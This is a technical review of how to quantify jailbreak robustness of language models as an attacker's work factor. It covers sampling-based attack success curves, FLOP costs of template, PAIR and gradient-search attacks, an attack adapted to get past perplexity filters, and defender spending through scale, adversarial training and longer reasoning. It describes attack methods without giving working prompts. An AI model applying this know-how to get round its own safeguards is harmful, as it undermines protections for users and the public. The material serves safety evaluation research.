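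Even a small positive μ greatly reduces the work factor. With C = 1, ν = 0.4 and μ = 0, the attacker needs about 1,800 attempts per request for 95% success and 100,000 for 99%. Raising μ to 0.001 lowers these figures to about 500 and 1,600, which is a reduction by a factor of about 60 at 99%.

### Biroli's barrier model

Marco Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* rejects both the fixed power law and the crossover. It models a harmful answer as a particle that must cross a barrier. Each request has a base barrier, which safety training raises. Each random variation of the prompt adds a second barrier, whose height differs between variations. The probability of a harmful answer falls exponentially with the total height. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, makes the second barrier easier to cross but leaves the first unchanged.

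Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of the base barrier, the average and spread of a request's sensitivity to variations, and the correlation between the two. If the attacker asks for only one answer per variation, two numbers are enough. Averaging over variations gives each request a single effective barrier, E = −ln(p_b), so a barrier of 3 means a success probability of e^(−3), or about 5%. Across requests, E is close to a normal distribution with mean μ_E and standard deviation σ_E. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then:

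1 − ASR(N) ≈ average over E of exp(−N × e^(−E))

The term inside the average is the old (1 − p_b)^N, written with e^(−E) for p_b and simplified for small probabilities.

If E is normal, p_b is log-normal, and very small values of p_b become rare faster than under any power law. A log-log plot of unbroken requests against N would then bend steadily downwards, but it looks straight over a short range, so people could mistake it for a power law. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the local slope rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed exponent.

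Biroli fitted the model to five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. One was Qwen2.5-7B before instruction or safety training, which had a mean barrier of 0.72, equivalent to a success probability of about 49% per attempt. The trained version had a mean barrier of 4.40, or 1.2%.

The main test of the log-normal curve used 400 harmful requests and two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Biroli fitted the five numbers to 100 variations per request and compared the forecast with a separate run of 10,000. On average, the forecast share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with about 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta curve. On the smaller model the two curves were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so tests with small budgets could easily fail to show the difference. The log-normal curve also did better when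 Biroli changed the judge and when he forecast requests left out of the fit.

These results favour the log-normal curve, at least for small models and this kind of attack, but they don't show that using it reduces the amount of testing needed. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, to forecast a run with 10,000. Feng and colleagues predicted the result of 1,000 attempts from only 100.

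### Is the crossover real?

For both Qwen models, the share of requests left unbroken eventually approached an exponential decline, and Biroli thinks this is because the number of requests was limited. After enough attempts, the attack has probably broken every request except the hardest. The curve then follows the chance that this one request remains unbroken, which always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A larger set would usually contain a harder request, so the exponential decline would begin later.

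Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated, which took more attempts for larger subsets. For the full set on the smaller Qwen model, this happened at about 100 attempts under the main judge. The exception in the 2024 data, Llama 3 8B, fits the same explanation.

This doesn't settle which explanation is right for the attacks that Halder and colleagues studied, because Biroli added random noise and did not test optimised strings. A string that makes every request easier would make the exponential stage start earlier under either explanation, by creating a floor or by exhausting a finite set sooner. Running the subset test on optimised strings would help to distinguish the two, since with a true floor, the crossover would stay at about the same N however many requests the tester added.

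How much the answer matters depends on the target. In a set of 400 requests, the hardest one accounts for 0.25% of the total, while an ASR of 95% leaves 20 unbroken. If Biroli is right, the exponential stage has little effect on a work factor at 95%, but a real floor could lower that work factor severalfold, as in the example with μ = 0.001.

### Reading off 50% and 95%

The first step in deriving a work factor from Biroli's fitted numbers is to convert the mean barrier into attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean is 4.40, so a typical request takes e^4.40, or about 81, attempts on average. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the mean is 3.03, or about 21 attempts.

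A hard request is one whose barrier is higher than those of 95% of the others. In a normal distribution, that barrier lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Qwen's standard deviation is 1.76, so its hard request has a barrier of 4.40 + 1.645 × 1.76 = 7.30, or about 1,470 attempts. Gemma's standard deviation is only 0.69, so its hard request has a barrier of 4.17, or about 64 attempts.

Those figures don't account for chance, which makes some hard requests succeed early and some easier ones take longer. The last step is therefore to put the whole distribution into the formula and solve for the N that gives the target. The table also includes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

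| Model | Mean barrier | Standard deviation | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 49 | 1,430 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3.03 | 0.69 | 14 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.75 | 1.89 | 9 | 330 |

Reaching 50% success takes about three and a half times as many attempts on Qwen as on Gemma, and reaching 95% takes about 15 times as many. Going from 50% to 95% takes nearly 30 times the attempts on Qwen and less than seven times on Gemma. The gap widens because the requests are all of similar difficulty on Gemma, so an attack that breaks half of them will soon break most of the rest, while Qwen has a long tail of hard requests.

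These budgets are the maximum number of attempts per request, and an attacker who stops once a request succeeds makes fewer on average. With a budget of 1,430, the attacker would average about 210 attempts on Qwen, compared with 23 on Gemma with a budget of 93. The work factor defined earlier counts expected attempts, so the gap at 95% is about ninefold.

Llama takes fewer attempts than Gemma at the 50% target but over three times as many at the 95% target. The difference at 50% is within the uncertainty of the fit, so this reversal might not be real. However, Feng and colleagues observed one directly between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. After one attempt, a trained program that generates strings to add to a request had a higher success rate than simple random changes to the text. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts they succeeded 93% of the time against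 its 75%, as scored by one judge. A tester who reports a work factor at only one target can therefore rank two attacks, or two models, in the wrong order for someone who cares about a different target.

The example illustrates the method but can't rank the models, because Biroli tuned the attack separately for each one. He added random noise to the numerical form in which the model receives the text, which requires a copy of the model, and aimed for a median success rate of 1–5% per attempt. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, halving the noise raised the mean barrier from about 3.1 to 6.8, which means about 40 times as many attempts on a typical request. The absolute figures also depend on the judge, whose errors accumulate over thousands of attempts. Biroli read a sample of that model's answers without seeing the verdicts and found only 14% of those flagged by the main judge to be harmful.

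### Errors beyond the data

A small error in a forecast success rate can become a large error in a work factor. Feng and colleagues turn their curve around to find the number of attempts needed for a target rate τ:

N = n × [(1 − ASR(n)) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Suppose the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts. The attacker reaches 95% at about 18,000 attempts if α is 0.4, and at about 102,000 if α is 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, the two curves predict success rates of 84% and 80%. A tester might dismiss this four-point difference, but it corresponds to a more than fivefold difference in the attempts needed to reach 95%. The curves are so flat there that a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of attempts.

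The formula works well for short extrapolations. Using data from 200 attempts per request, the team predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The measured figures were 484, 320 and 223, all within two and a half times the 200 attempts used for the fit.

Over longer extrapolations, the direction of the error depends on how the fitted curve differs from the true one. If the true curve bends as Biroli's does, a power law makes the model look safer than it is. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, his fit gives an ASR of about 63% at 100 attempts. A power law extended from that point with the slope of his curve there reaches 95% at about 5,900 attempts, while his curve reaches it at 1,430. A defender who relied on the power law would overestimate the number of attempts an attacker needs by a factor of about four.

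A straight line can also underestimate the number of attempts needed. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe a set of requests in which two power laws add together, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. As an invented example, let the unbroken share be 0.98 × N^(−0.5) + 0.02 × N^(−0.1). A line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts 99% success at about 17,000 attempts, but the true figure is about 78,000, because the second term is too small to notice at 100 attempts and dominates later.

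The worst mistake is to treat requests that have resisted so far as unbreakable. Feng and colleagues applied the usual shortcut, which makes this mistake, to random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini. The predicted attack success rate (ASR) levelled off at 77% under one judge, which implies an infinite work factor for a 90% target. The measured ASR was 93% at 1,000 attempts, so the attacker needed fewer than 1,000 attempts per request to reach 90%.

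Kazdan and colleagues also object to the way people fit straight lines to these plots. The points on a success curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. Ordinary line-fitting ignores both problems. Like Feng, they instead fit the success counts of individual requests. They also suggest dividing attempts unevenly among requests. Knowing whether a request works 25% or 75% of the time barely helps predict results at large N, so most attempts should go to requests that have rarely or never succeeded. In simulations, this helped most when there were a few very hard requests among many easy ones. On real data, they had difficulty isolating the benefit.

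A tester can avoid most of these errors by choosing a target that the attack reaches within the tested budget. If the attack doesn't reach the target, an honest report gives a censored result, such as "more than 10,000 attempts by this attack", possibly with a range of estimates from several curves. Publishing the number of requests also helps, because 100 requests give little information about a target of 99%.

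Even a well-measured number of attempts applies only to one attack. Hughes and colleagues combined random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, in which the prompt contains a long series of examples of a model complying. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the attempts needed for 74% success from about 6,000 to 274. But the 274 prompts are much longer, so the attacker's computing falls by a smaller factor than the number of attempts.

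## Computing operations: putting different attacks on one scale

A count of attempts leaves out the length of each prompt and whatever the attacker computes between attempts, such as having a second model rewrite the prompt. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) measures all of this work in one unit.

### How to count

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model uses each of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, the ordinary calculation from input to output, therefore takes about:

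FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes a 250-token answer performs 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 250 = 3.5 × 10^12 operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. Some attacks also need a backward pass, which computes how changing each part of the input would change the output and takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. The tester adds up the operations for every model the attack uses.

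Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used total FLOPs in this way to compare five attacks. They noted that an attacker who copies a ready-made jailbreak from a list performs no operations to create it, so the attack counts as zero FLOPs. The count also omits some of the work behind two of their five attacks, which start from prompts or strings that someone prepared earlier. Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made material has limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against it. That may be true, but attackers still benefit from the uncounted work until the patch arrives.

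### Ten models and three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues applied the method to ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from a second test set, JailbreakBench, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. After each step, a judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled the answer safe or unsafe, and the attack stopped at the first unsafe answer.

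The attack that uses the least compute picks at random from eight fixed templates, such as a role-play framing, and inserts the request. PAIR has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite the prompt after each refusal. GCG, the gradient search, appends a string of 20 tokens to the request. At each step it uses a backward pass to find promising substitutions, tests 128 of them with forward passes, and keeps the best. This requires a copy of the target model.

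The following table gives the number of computing operations for each part of a step against a 7-billion-parameter target. The lengths are typical values from the paper, except for the attacker model's 1,000 tokens, which is an assumption.

| Part of one step | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target writes 250 tokens | 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 250 | 3.5 |
| Judge reads 2,000 tokens | 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 2,000 | 32 |
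| PAIR's attacker model handles 1,000 tokens | 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 1,000 | 14 |
| Gradient search on a 100-token text | 131 × 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 100 | 183 |

The 131 is the 128 trial substitutions plus 3 for the backward pass and its overheads. A step therefore takes about 36 TFLOPs with templates, 50 with PAIR and 219 with gradient search, although all three send the target one finished prompt per step.

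The formula for the target model's compute covers only the tokens the model writes, whereas Boreiko and colleagues also count those it reads. The difference is small for short templates, but the first formula would leave out most of the compute for an attack like many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on very long prompts.

For each budget up to ten steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the average number of operations per request against the share of requests broken, and call the result a risk-compute curve. They summarise it with two numbers, compute to 50% risk and average efficiency. Compute to 50% risk is the average number of operations per request at the first tested budget that breaks half the requests, which is nearly W_A(50%). Average efficiency is meant to describe the whole curve. The paper defines it as the area under the curve divided by the highest average number of operations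 per request, which would give a unitless number between 0 and 1. But it reports the results in risk per TFLOP, so the actual calculation must include another division that the formula omits. Compute to 50% risk is safer to use because its definition doesn't have this discrepancy.

The next table gives that number in TFLOPs for HarmBench, with the attack success rate (ASR) after ten steps in brackets. It covers nine of the models, because the tenth served only as the target of a transfer test.

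| Model | Gradient search | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
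| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Templates reach 50% with the least computation on every model, so they alone set the work factor W_S(50%) for these three attacks. It ranges from 8.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs. The gradient-search column shows how the models differ internally, but an attacker who wanted half the requests to succeed would use templates instead.

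### Size, training and type of harm

Gradient search takes 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest (399.7 versus 20.0 TFLOPs), while templates take only 2.8 times as much (22.8 versus 8.2). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation but little against those that need less. The ratios on JailbreakBench were almost the same, at 19.8 and 2.7.

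Tulu 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, so researchers can measure how each stage affects robustness. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The model was hardest to break after SFT. By the end of training, the compute needed for the template attack had fallen by about half, from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs, and the attack's ASR had risen from 50% to 90%.

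Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the DPO data contained too few attacks and that RLVR's rewards did not encourage the model to keep refusing, but they did not test either explanation. Their results broadly agree with an informal update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini came from the combination of initial training and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautioned against assuming the same of other models.

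The 52.4 figure is less certain than the others. Templates broke an average of 50% of requests on the SFT model after ten steps across ten seeds, so some runs probably ended just below half. A run that never reaches 50% is treated as needing infinite computation, and the paper gives no rule for averaging infinite and finite values.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning to make it safer. That training raised the compute needed for PAIR from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs and for templates from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. But it made the model more vulnerable to gradient search, raising the attack success rate (ASR) from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, while gradient search finds strings that look nothing like ordinary language.

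The measured effect of the safety training depends on the target success rate. At a 50% target, the work factor rose by only 16%. At 90%, PAIR could break the original model within ten steps, but none of the three attacks could break the safety-trained one. The training seems to have helped most with the requests that were already hardest to get answered, and a work factor measured at 50% barely reflects that.

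The computing an attack needs also differs by type of harm. With templates, reaching 50% on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computing for harassment as for cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, which divides harms differently, the hardest category took about three times as much as the easiest. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack gained more per operation on the safety-trained model than on the original. The work factor for cybercrime is therefore more useful to a developer mainly worried about hacking than the overall figure, which includes harassment requests that take far more computing to get through. The order of the categories may differ for other models or attacks. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, found that misinformation was typically the easiest kind of harm to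 elicit, while Ehghaghi and colleagues found it among the categories where safety training most increased the computing needed.

### Searching on one model to attack another

An attacker who can't get a copy of the target model can run gradient search on a small open model and send the resulting string to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B as the target. The strings worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more of the same search would probably have added little.

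The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the strings: the description of the experiment gives the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 after DPO, but the results give Qwen2.5 0.5B. The difference matters because each step of the search takes 16 times as much computation on the larger model. The efficiency figures suggest it was the smaller one. The transferred attack has an average efficiency of 4.9, against 1.0 for gradient search aimed directly at the Tulu model. If the strings had come from Tulu, the search would have taken just as much computation per step and succeeded far less often, so its efficiency could hardly have been five times higher.

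The transferred attack never reached the 50% target, so transfer saved the attacker no compute there, although the paper presents it as a way to do so. A saving is plausible at lower targets, but the study didn't run gradient search directly on Qwen3-8B, so there is no figure to compare against. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, and strings might transfer less well between unrelated models.

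### The judge's share of the bill

The reported totals don't agree with the paper's formula. Each request involves judging at least one answer, so no total can be lower than the compute for one judgement. According to the paper, the judge reads 1,800 to 2,200 tokens on average, which takes at least 29 TFLOPs. Ten of the 24 finite totals in the table are below that, including the 22.8 TFLOPs for templates on Qwen2.5 7B.

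Gradient search has a similar problem. By the formula, one step on an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 168 TFLOPs, but the reported total for the Tulu 3 base model is 59.3 TFLOPs. Even if half the requests had needed no search, the average would still be at least 84 TFLOPs.

Neither the main text nor the appendices explain the mismatch. The stated lengths may be in characters, with about four characters to an English token. The paper does use characters to limit how much of the prompt and answer the judge sees. If so, the judge processes about 500 tokens, which takes 8 TFLOPs, and a step of gradient search on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 42 to 63 TFLOPs. Both sets of totals would then make sense, but this explanation is a guess.

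It would also change the meaning of the result on model size. If a judgement takes 8 TFLOPs, it makes up nearly all of the 8.2 reported for templates on the smallest Qwen model. The 2.8-fold increase also suggests that judging makes up most of that total, without any guess about units. An answer from the 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 times as many operations as one of the same length from the 0.5-billion-parameter model. For the total to rise only 2.8-fold, most of the smaller model's total must be computation that doesn't depend on the target's size, and the judge is the only source of such computation in the template attack.

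With the shorter lengths and no judge, a rough calculation gives an increase in compute of about 30-fold for templates and 60-fold for gradient search. Compute still grows faster for gradient search, but the ratio between the two increases falls from about seven to two. Much of the contrast between low-compute and high-compute attacks therefore depends on whether the analyst chooses to count a judge as part of the attack. An automated attack on thousands of requests needs a judge, while a person with a single request can see whether the model refused.

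### Ten steps and a lenient judge

The entries marked "not reached" are censored, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped gradient search after ten steps of 128 trial substitutions, or 1,280 per request. Boreiko and colleagues allowed 500 steps of 512, which is 200 times as many, and gradient search still broke only 36% of requests on Llama 2 7B and 70% on Vicuna-13B. A longer search might therefore make some of the infinite values finite, but not necessarily all of them.

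The two studies also disagree about which kind of attack is better. In the ten-step tests, PAIR had a higher ASR than gradient search on seven of the nine models and tied on the other two, and it always needed less compute where both reached 50%. Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of attack by FLOPs and also found that rewriting prompts tends to be more efficient than optimising strings. Boreiko and colleagues found the reverse, with gradient search averaging an ASR of 28% over ten models and PAIR 13%. PRS, which adds a random search for a string to a hand-written template, averaged 89%.

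Several differences could account for this. Boreiko and colleagues gave gradient search far more steps and put a safety instruction in front of every conversation. They also used a judge that compares the answer with the original harmful request. The judge in the ten-step study is given only the latest version of the prompt, which is a serious weakness when the attack works by rewriting. In that study's example of a PAIR success, the original request was about pirating files without getting caught. By the tenth step it had become a request for help sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the ordinary answer as unsafe. The table's operation counts for PAIR are therefore probably too low. This error should affect templates less because they keep the original request.

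Curve-fitting can't replace the missing steps. Wang and colleagues fit a curve that rises and then levels off, but the ceiling it predicts can be badly wrong, as it was for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini.

### Bits and seconds

Cryptographers would write the 22.8 TFLOPs that templates need on Qwen2.5 7B as about 2^44.4 operations, and the 399.7 TFLOPs for gradient search as about 2^48.5. The formula log2(T/ε) divides each count by the success rate, here one half, which adds one bit. The model's security level is that of the attack that needs the least computation, so it is about 45 bits against these three attacks.

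An average search for a 56-bit DES key takes 2^55 trial encryptions, about 1,600 times the number of operations in the template attack, and each trial encryption takes many operations. The comparison with DES gives only a sense of scale, because a longer key adds bits to a cipher's work factor with almost no extra computation per encryption. Here, a model 14 times larger gained only 1.5 bits against templates and needed about 14 times as much computation for every answer.

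The tests ran on an Nvidia L40S, a graphics processor with a top speed of about 362 TFLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 22.8 TFLOPs would take 0.06 seconds and 399.7 would take 1.1 seconds. The real tests were much slower. A run over 200 requests took 0.5 to 1 hour with templates or PAIR (9 to 18 seconds per request) and 3 to 10 hours with gradient search (54 to 180 seconds per request). Part of the difference is that these times cover up to ten steps, even if the attack had already broken half the requests. Also, when a model writes one token at a time, the processor spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle.

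Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. The factor that converts FLOPs into time, energy or money varies between attacks, although they argue that it is fixed. Gradient search can keep the processor busy by testing many substitutions in parallel, while in PAIR, one model has to finish writing before the next can start. The count also depends on the software, because a program that stores its earlier calculations performs fewer operations than one that repeats them. Boreiko and colleagues say some of their totals assume no such storage.

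Even so, on models of this size, every attack in the study takes at most a few minutes of one processor's time per request, so the computing power needed would not deter anyone.

### When extra cost counts as security

Boreiko and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with two filters that block unnatural text, and adapted PRS to get past each. The first filter is based on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in ordinary writing. The second uses the language model itself to estimate how improbable the text is. The adapted attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests in both cases, but it used a median of 5.17 × 10^16 FLOPs against the first filter and 2.34 × 10^17 against the second.

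Measured by work factor, the second filter is better by a factor of 4.5, or about two bits. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this filter creates "a false sense of system robustness", because the jailbreaks still exist and are only harder to find. Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, say defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers.

A cipher's key always exists, and only the work of finding it protects the message, so the existence of jailbreaks can't settle the matter. A better argument against the second filter is that its advantage is small and may not last. Part of the extra work is running the language model to check whether each candidate would pass. An attacker who found a way to predict the result with little computation would avoid much of that work. Strings that pass the filter that takes less computation might already be a good starting point, because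 Boreiko and colleagues found that the two measures of unnaturalness agree well on ordinary text.

### Costs that don't convert into each other

A single total also assumes that an attacker can exchange one kind of computing for another. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects that operations on the attacker's own machine and operations on the target are different resources. The company that runs the target can limit an account's requests, look for signs of abuse and suspend the account, but it can't observe a helper model on the attacker's computer. Two attacks with the same total FLOPs may therefore carry very different risks of getting caught. For closed models, outsiders usually don't know the number of parameters, so they can't calculate the target's share of the total.

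He and colleagues instead gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 calls to the target and counted calls to the attacker's helper model separately. ReNeLLM, which has a helper model rewrite the request before sending it, averaged an ASR of 98.7% over five targets and needed only 3.9 target calls per request, but it may go through several rewrites for each prompt it sends. PAIR used more target calls and far fewer helper calls. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none of the attacks that use a helper model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at success rates of 30%, 60% and 90%. An attacker with a powerful computer but only one account would choose a different attack from someone with many accounts but no such computer, yet adding up FLOPs would give both the same ranking.

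Counting calls has its own gaps. As He and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores the length of the prompts, the price of using the model and the work of writing templates by hand. Writing the template can be almost all of the work in an attack. On the same Llama model, a single hand-written template called CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of requests on the first call. It used no helper model and no search, so its count is about as low as an attack's can be, whether in calls or in operations, but neither count includes the hours spent inventing the template.

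## Defender spending: does it raise the attacker's bill?

Most jailbreak tests hold the defence fixed and vary how much the attacker spends. But a developer who finds the work factor too low can also spend more, by training a larger model, training it against more attacks, or letting it reason for longer before it answers. The important measure is then how much this spending raises the work factor.

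### The exchange rate

Let D be the defender's spending and W the attacker's work factor at a fixed target success rate. The exchange rate between them is the slope of W against D on a plot with two logarithmic axes:

s = (change in log W) / (change in log D)

Doubling D multiplies W by 2^s. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on safety training and an attack costs $1,000. After ten doublings the developer is spending about $1 billion, and the attack costs:

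- about $32,000 if the slope is 0.5
- about $1 million if the slope is 1
- about $33 million if the slope is 1.5

If the slope of attacker cost against defender spending is below one, the attacker's cost shrinks relative to the defender's. The slope is very large for a cipher because extra key bits are nearly free.

Defender spending can be worthwhile even when the slope is below one. The developer pays for safety training once, and it protects against every attacker, while attackers who work separately each pay their own costs. Longer reasoning is less worthwhile at the same slope because the developer pays for it on every request, including harmless ones.

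### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) was the first large public study to vary both the attacker's and the defender's compute. It used ten Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same training data, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Most of the tests turned the models into classifiers that choose between two labels, in six tasks that included deciding whether an email is spam and which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. An attack succeeded if it flipped a label the model had got right. This setup needs no judge and works with very small models, but flipping a spam label isn't a jailbreak. Only one other task tested refusals of harmful questions, and the team did no adversarial training for it.

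All three attacks added a short string to the text. One picked tokens at random, one was the gradient search GCG, and the third, BEAST, built its string one token at a time from the most promising candidates. Success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing κ. Writing ρ for the attack success rate (ASR), the log-odds of success followed roughly a straight line:

log10(ρ / (1 − ρ)) ≈ a × log10(κ) + b

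At high success rates, the share of unbroken inputs therefore falls as κ^(−a), a power law like those for repeated sampling. Under the formula, raising the target success rate from 2% to 50% takes 49^(1/a) times as much computing, which is 49 times if a is 1 and about 2,400 times if a is 0.5.

Model size alone gave unreliable protection. When classifying film reviews, the smallest Pythia model changed its label on nearly every review under the GCG attack, while the largest did so on fewer than 20%. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's account of the project's first version, reports that random differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

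*HarmBench* (2024) also found no correlation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the benefit of size depends on the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large competition to hijack AI agents, found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's capability and its ASR.

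Counting an attack's operations can overstate how much a model's size protects it. Each attack step and each ordinary answer takes operations in proportion to the model's size, so the attacker's operations rise with the defender's at a slope of about one, even if the larger model takes no more steps to break. The number of steps is a better measure of how hard a model is to break. Larger Pythia models took more steps, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

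Adversarial training had a clearer effect. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples with their correct labels to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, initial adversarial training that used just 0.001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute cut the success rate at one attack budget from 50% to under 10%.

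Howe and colleagues then plotted the computing an attacker needs for 2% success against the computing used for adversarial training. On the spam task, the slope was below one at every model size, so doubling the training less than doubled the computing the attacker needed. They give no numerical slopes. The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so the attacker needed more computing for the same amount of training. They argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing than defending it.

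Canale (2026) later reanalyzed the same data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the adversarial training needed to push the ASR below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training. An attack with the same number of steps takes ten times as much compute on the larger model, which implies an exchange rate across sizes of 1/0.60, or about 1.7.

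That favorable result for the defender leaves out the computing used for the larger model's original training, which grows tenfold for a Pythia model ten times larger. A developer who trained the larger model only to gain robustness would have to count that computing, and the exchange rate would fall back to about one. Extrapolating to much larger models is also risky. Canale proves that if the defender's burden is a sum of parts growing at different rates, a curve fitted to small models underestimates its growth at large sizes.

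The defender's effort also adds less to the attacker's work when the attacker changes method, because training that makes one attack harder raises the work factor only until another attack becomes the easiest. Models trained against GCG strings at the end of the text did resist BEAST better too. When the attacker put the GCG string 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection, but when the string was at the start, no model size was reliably protected.

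Even the finding about which models generalise best changed between versions of the project. Training against random strings helped against GCG only in larger models in the first version, but it helped smaller models more in the final one.

### Reasoning for longer

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the developer can control how much it writes. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied that amount for OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks. In most tests they also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the prompt or the number of attempts.

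The clearest gains came on tasks with one right answer. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. For any fixed attack length, the attacker's success rate tended to zero as the model did more reasoning. In most settings, the same happened with prompt injection, where the attacker planted instructions in a web page. These results show that reasoning helps at a fixed attack budget, but the paper doesn't report the exchange rate, which is how fast the attacker's budget must grow to keep the success rate constant.

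On harmful requests, o1 models became steadily more robust to 35 published static jailbreaks as they reasoned for longer. But when another model adapted each request over up to 25 attempts, it soon succeeded at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the judge and the model's policy. The attacker removed the harmful intent from the request, so the policy allowed an answer, but the judge still counted that answer as help with the original request. This explanation only partly excuses the result, because an attacker who gets useful information doesn't care whether the policy allowed it.

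The paper's closest equivalent to a work factor comes from a test in which forty people attacked o1-preview without knowing its reasoning level. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
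| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The number of attempts needed roughly doubled between the lowest and highest levels. The paper doesn't say how much computing each level used. If each level used twice as much as the one below, the defender's computing rose 16-fold and the slope was only about 0.26. The slope would be one only if the top level used about twice as much computing as the bottom one. An average over 20 successes is also uncertain by about a fifth, so the differences between the middle levels could be due to chance.

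An attacker can also interfere with how much a model reasons. The team found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, which left it easier to break. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

### Replies and later tests

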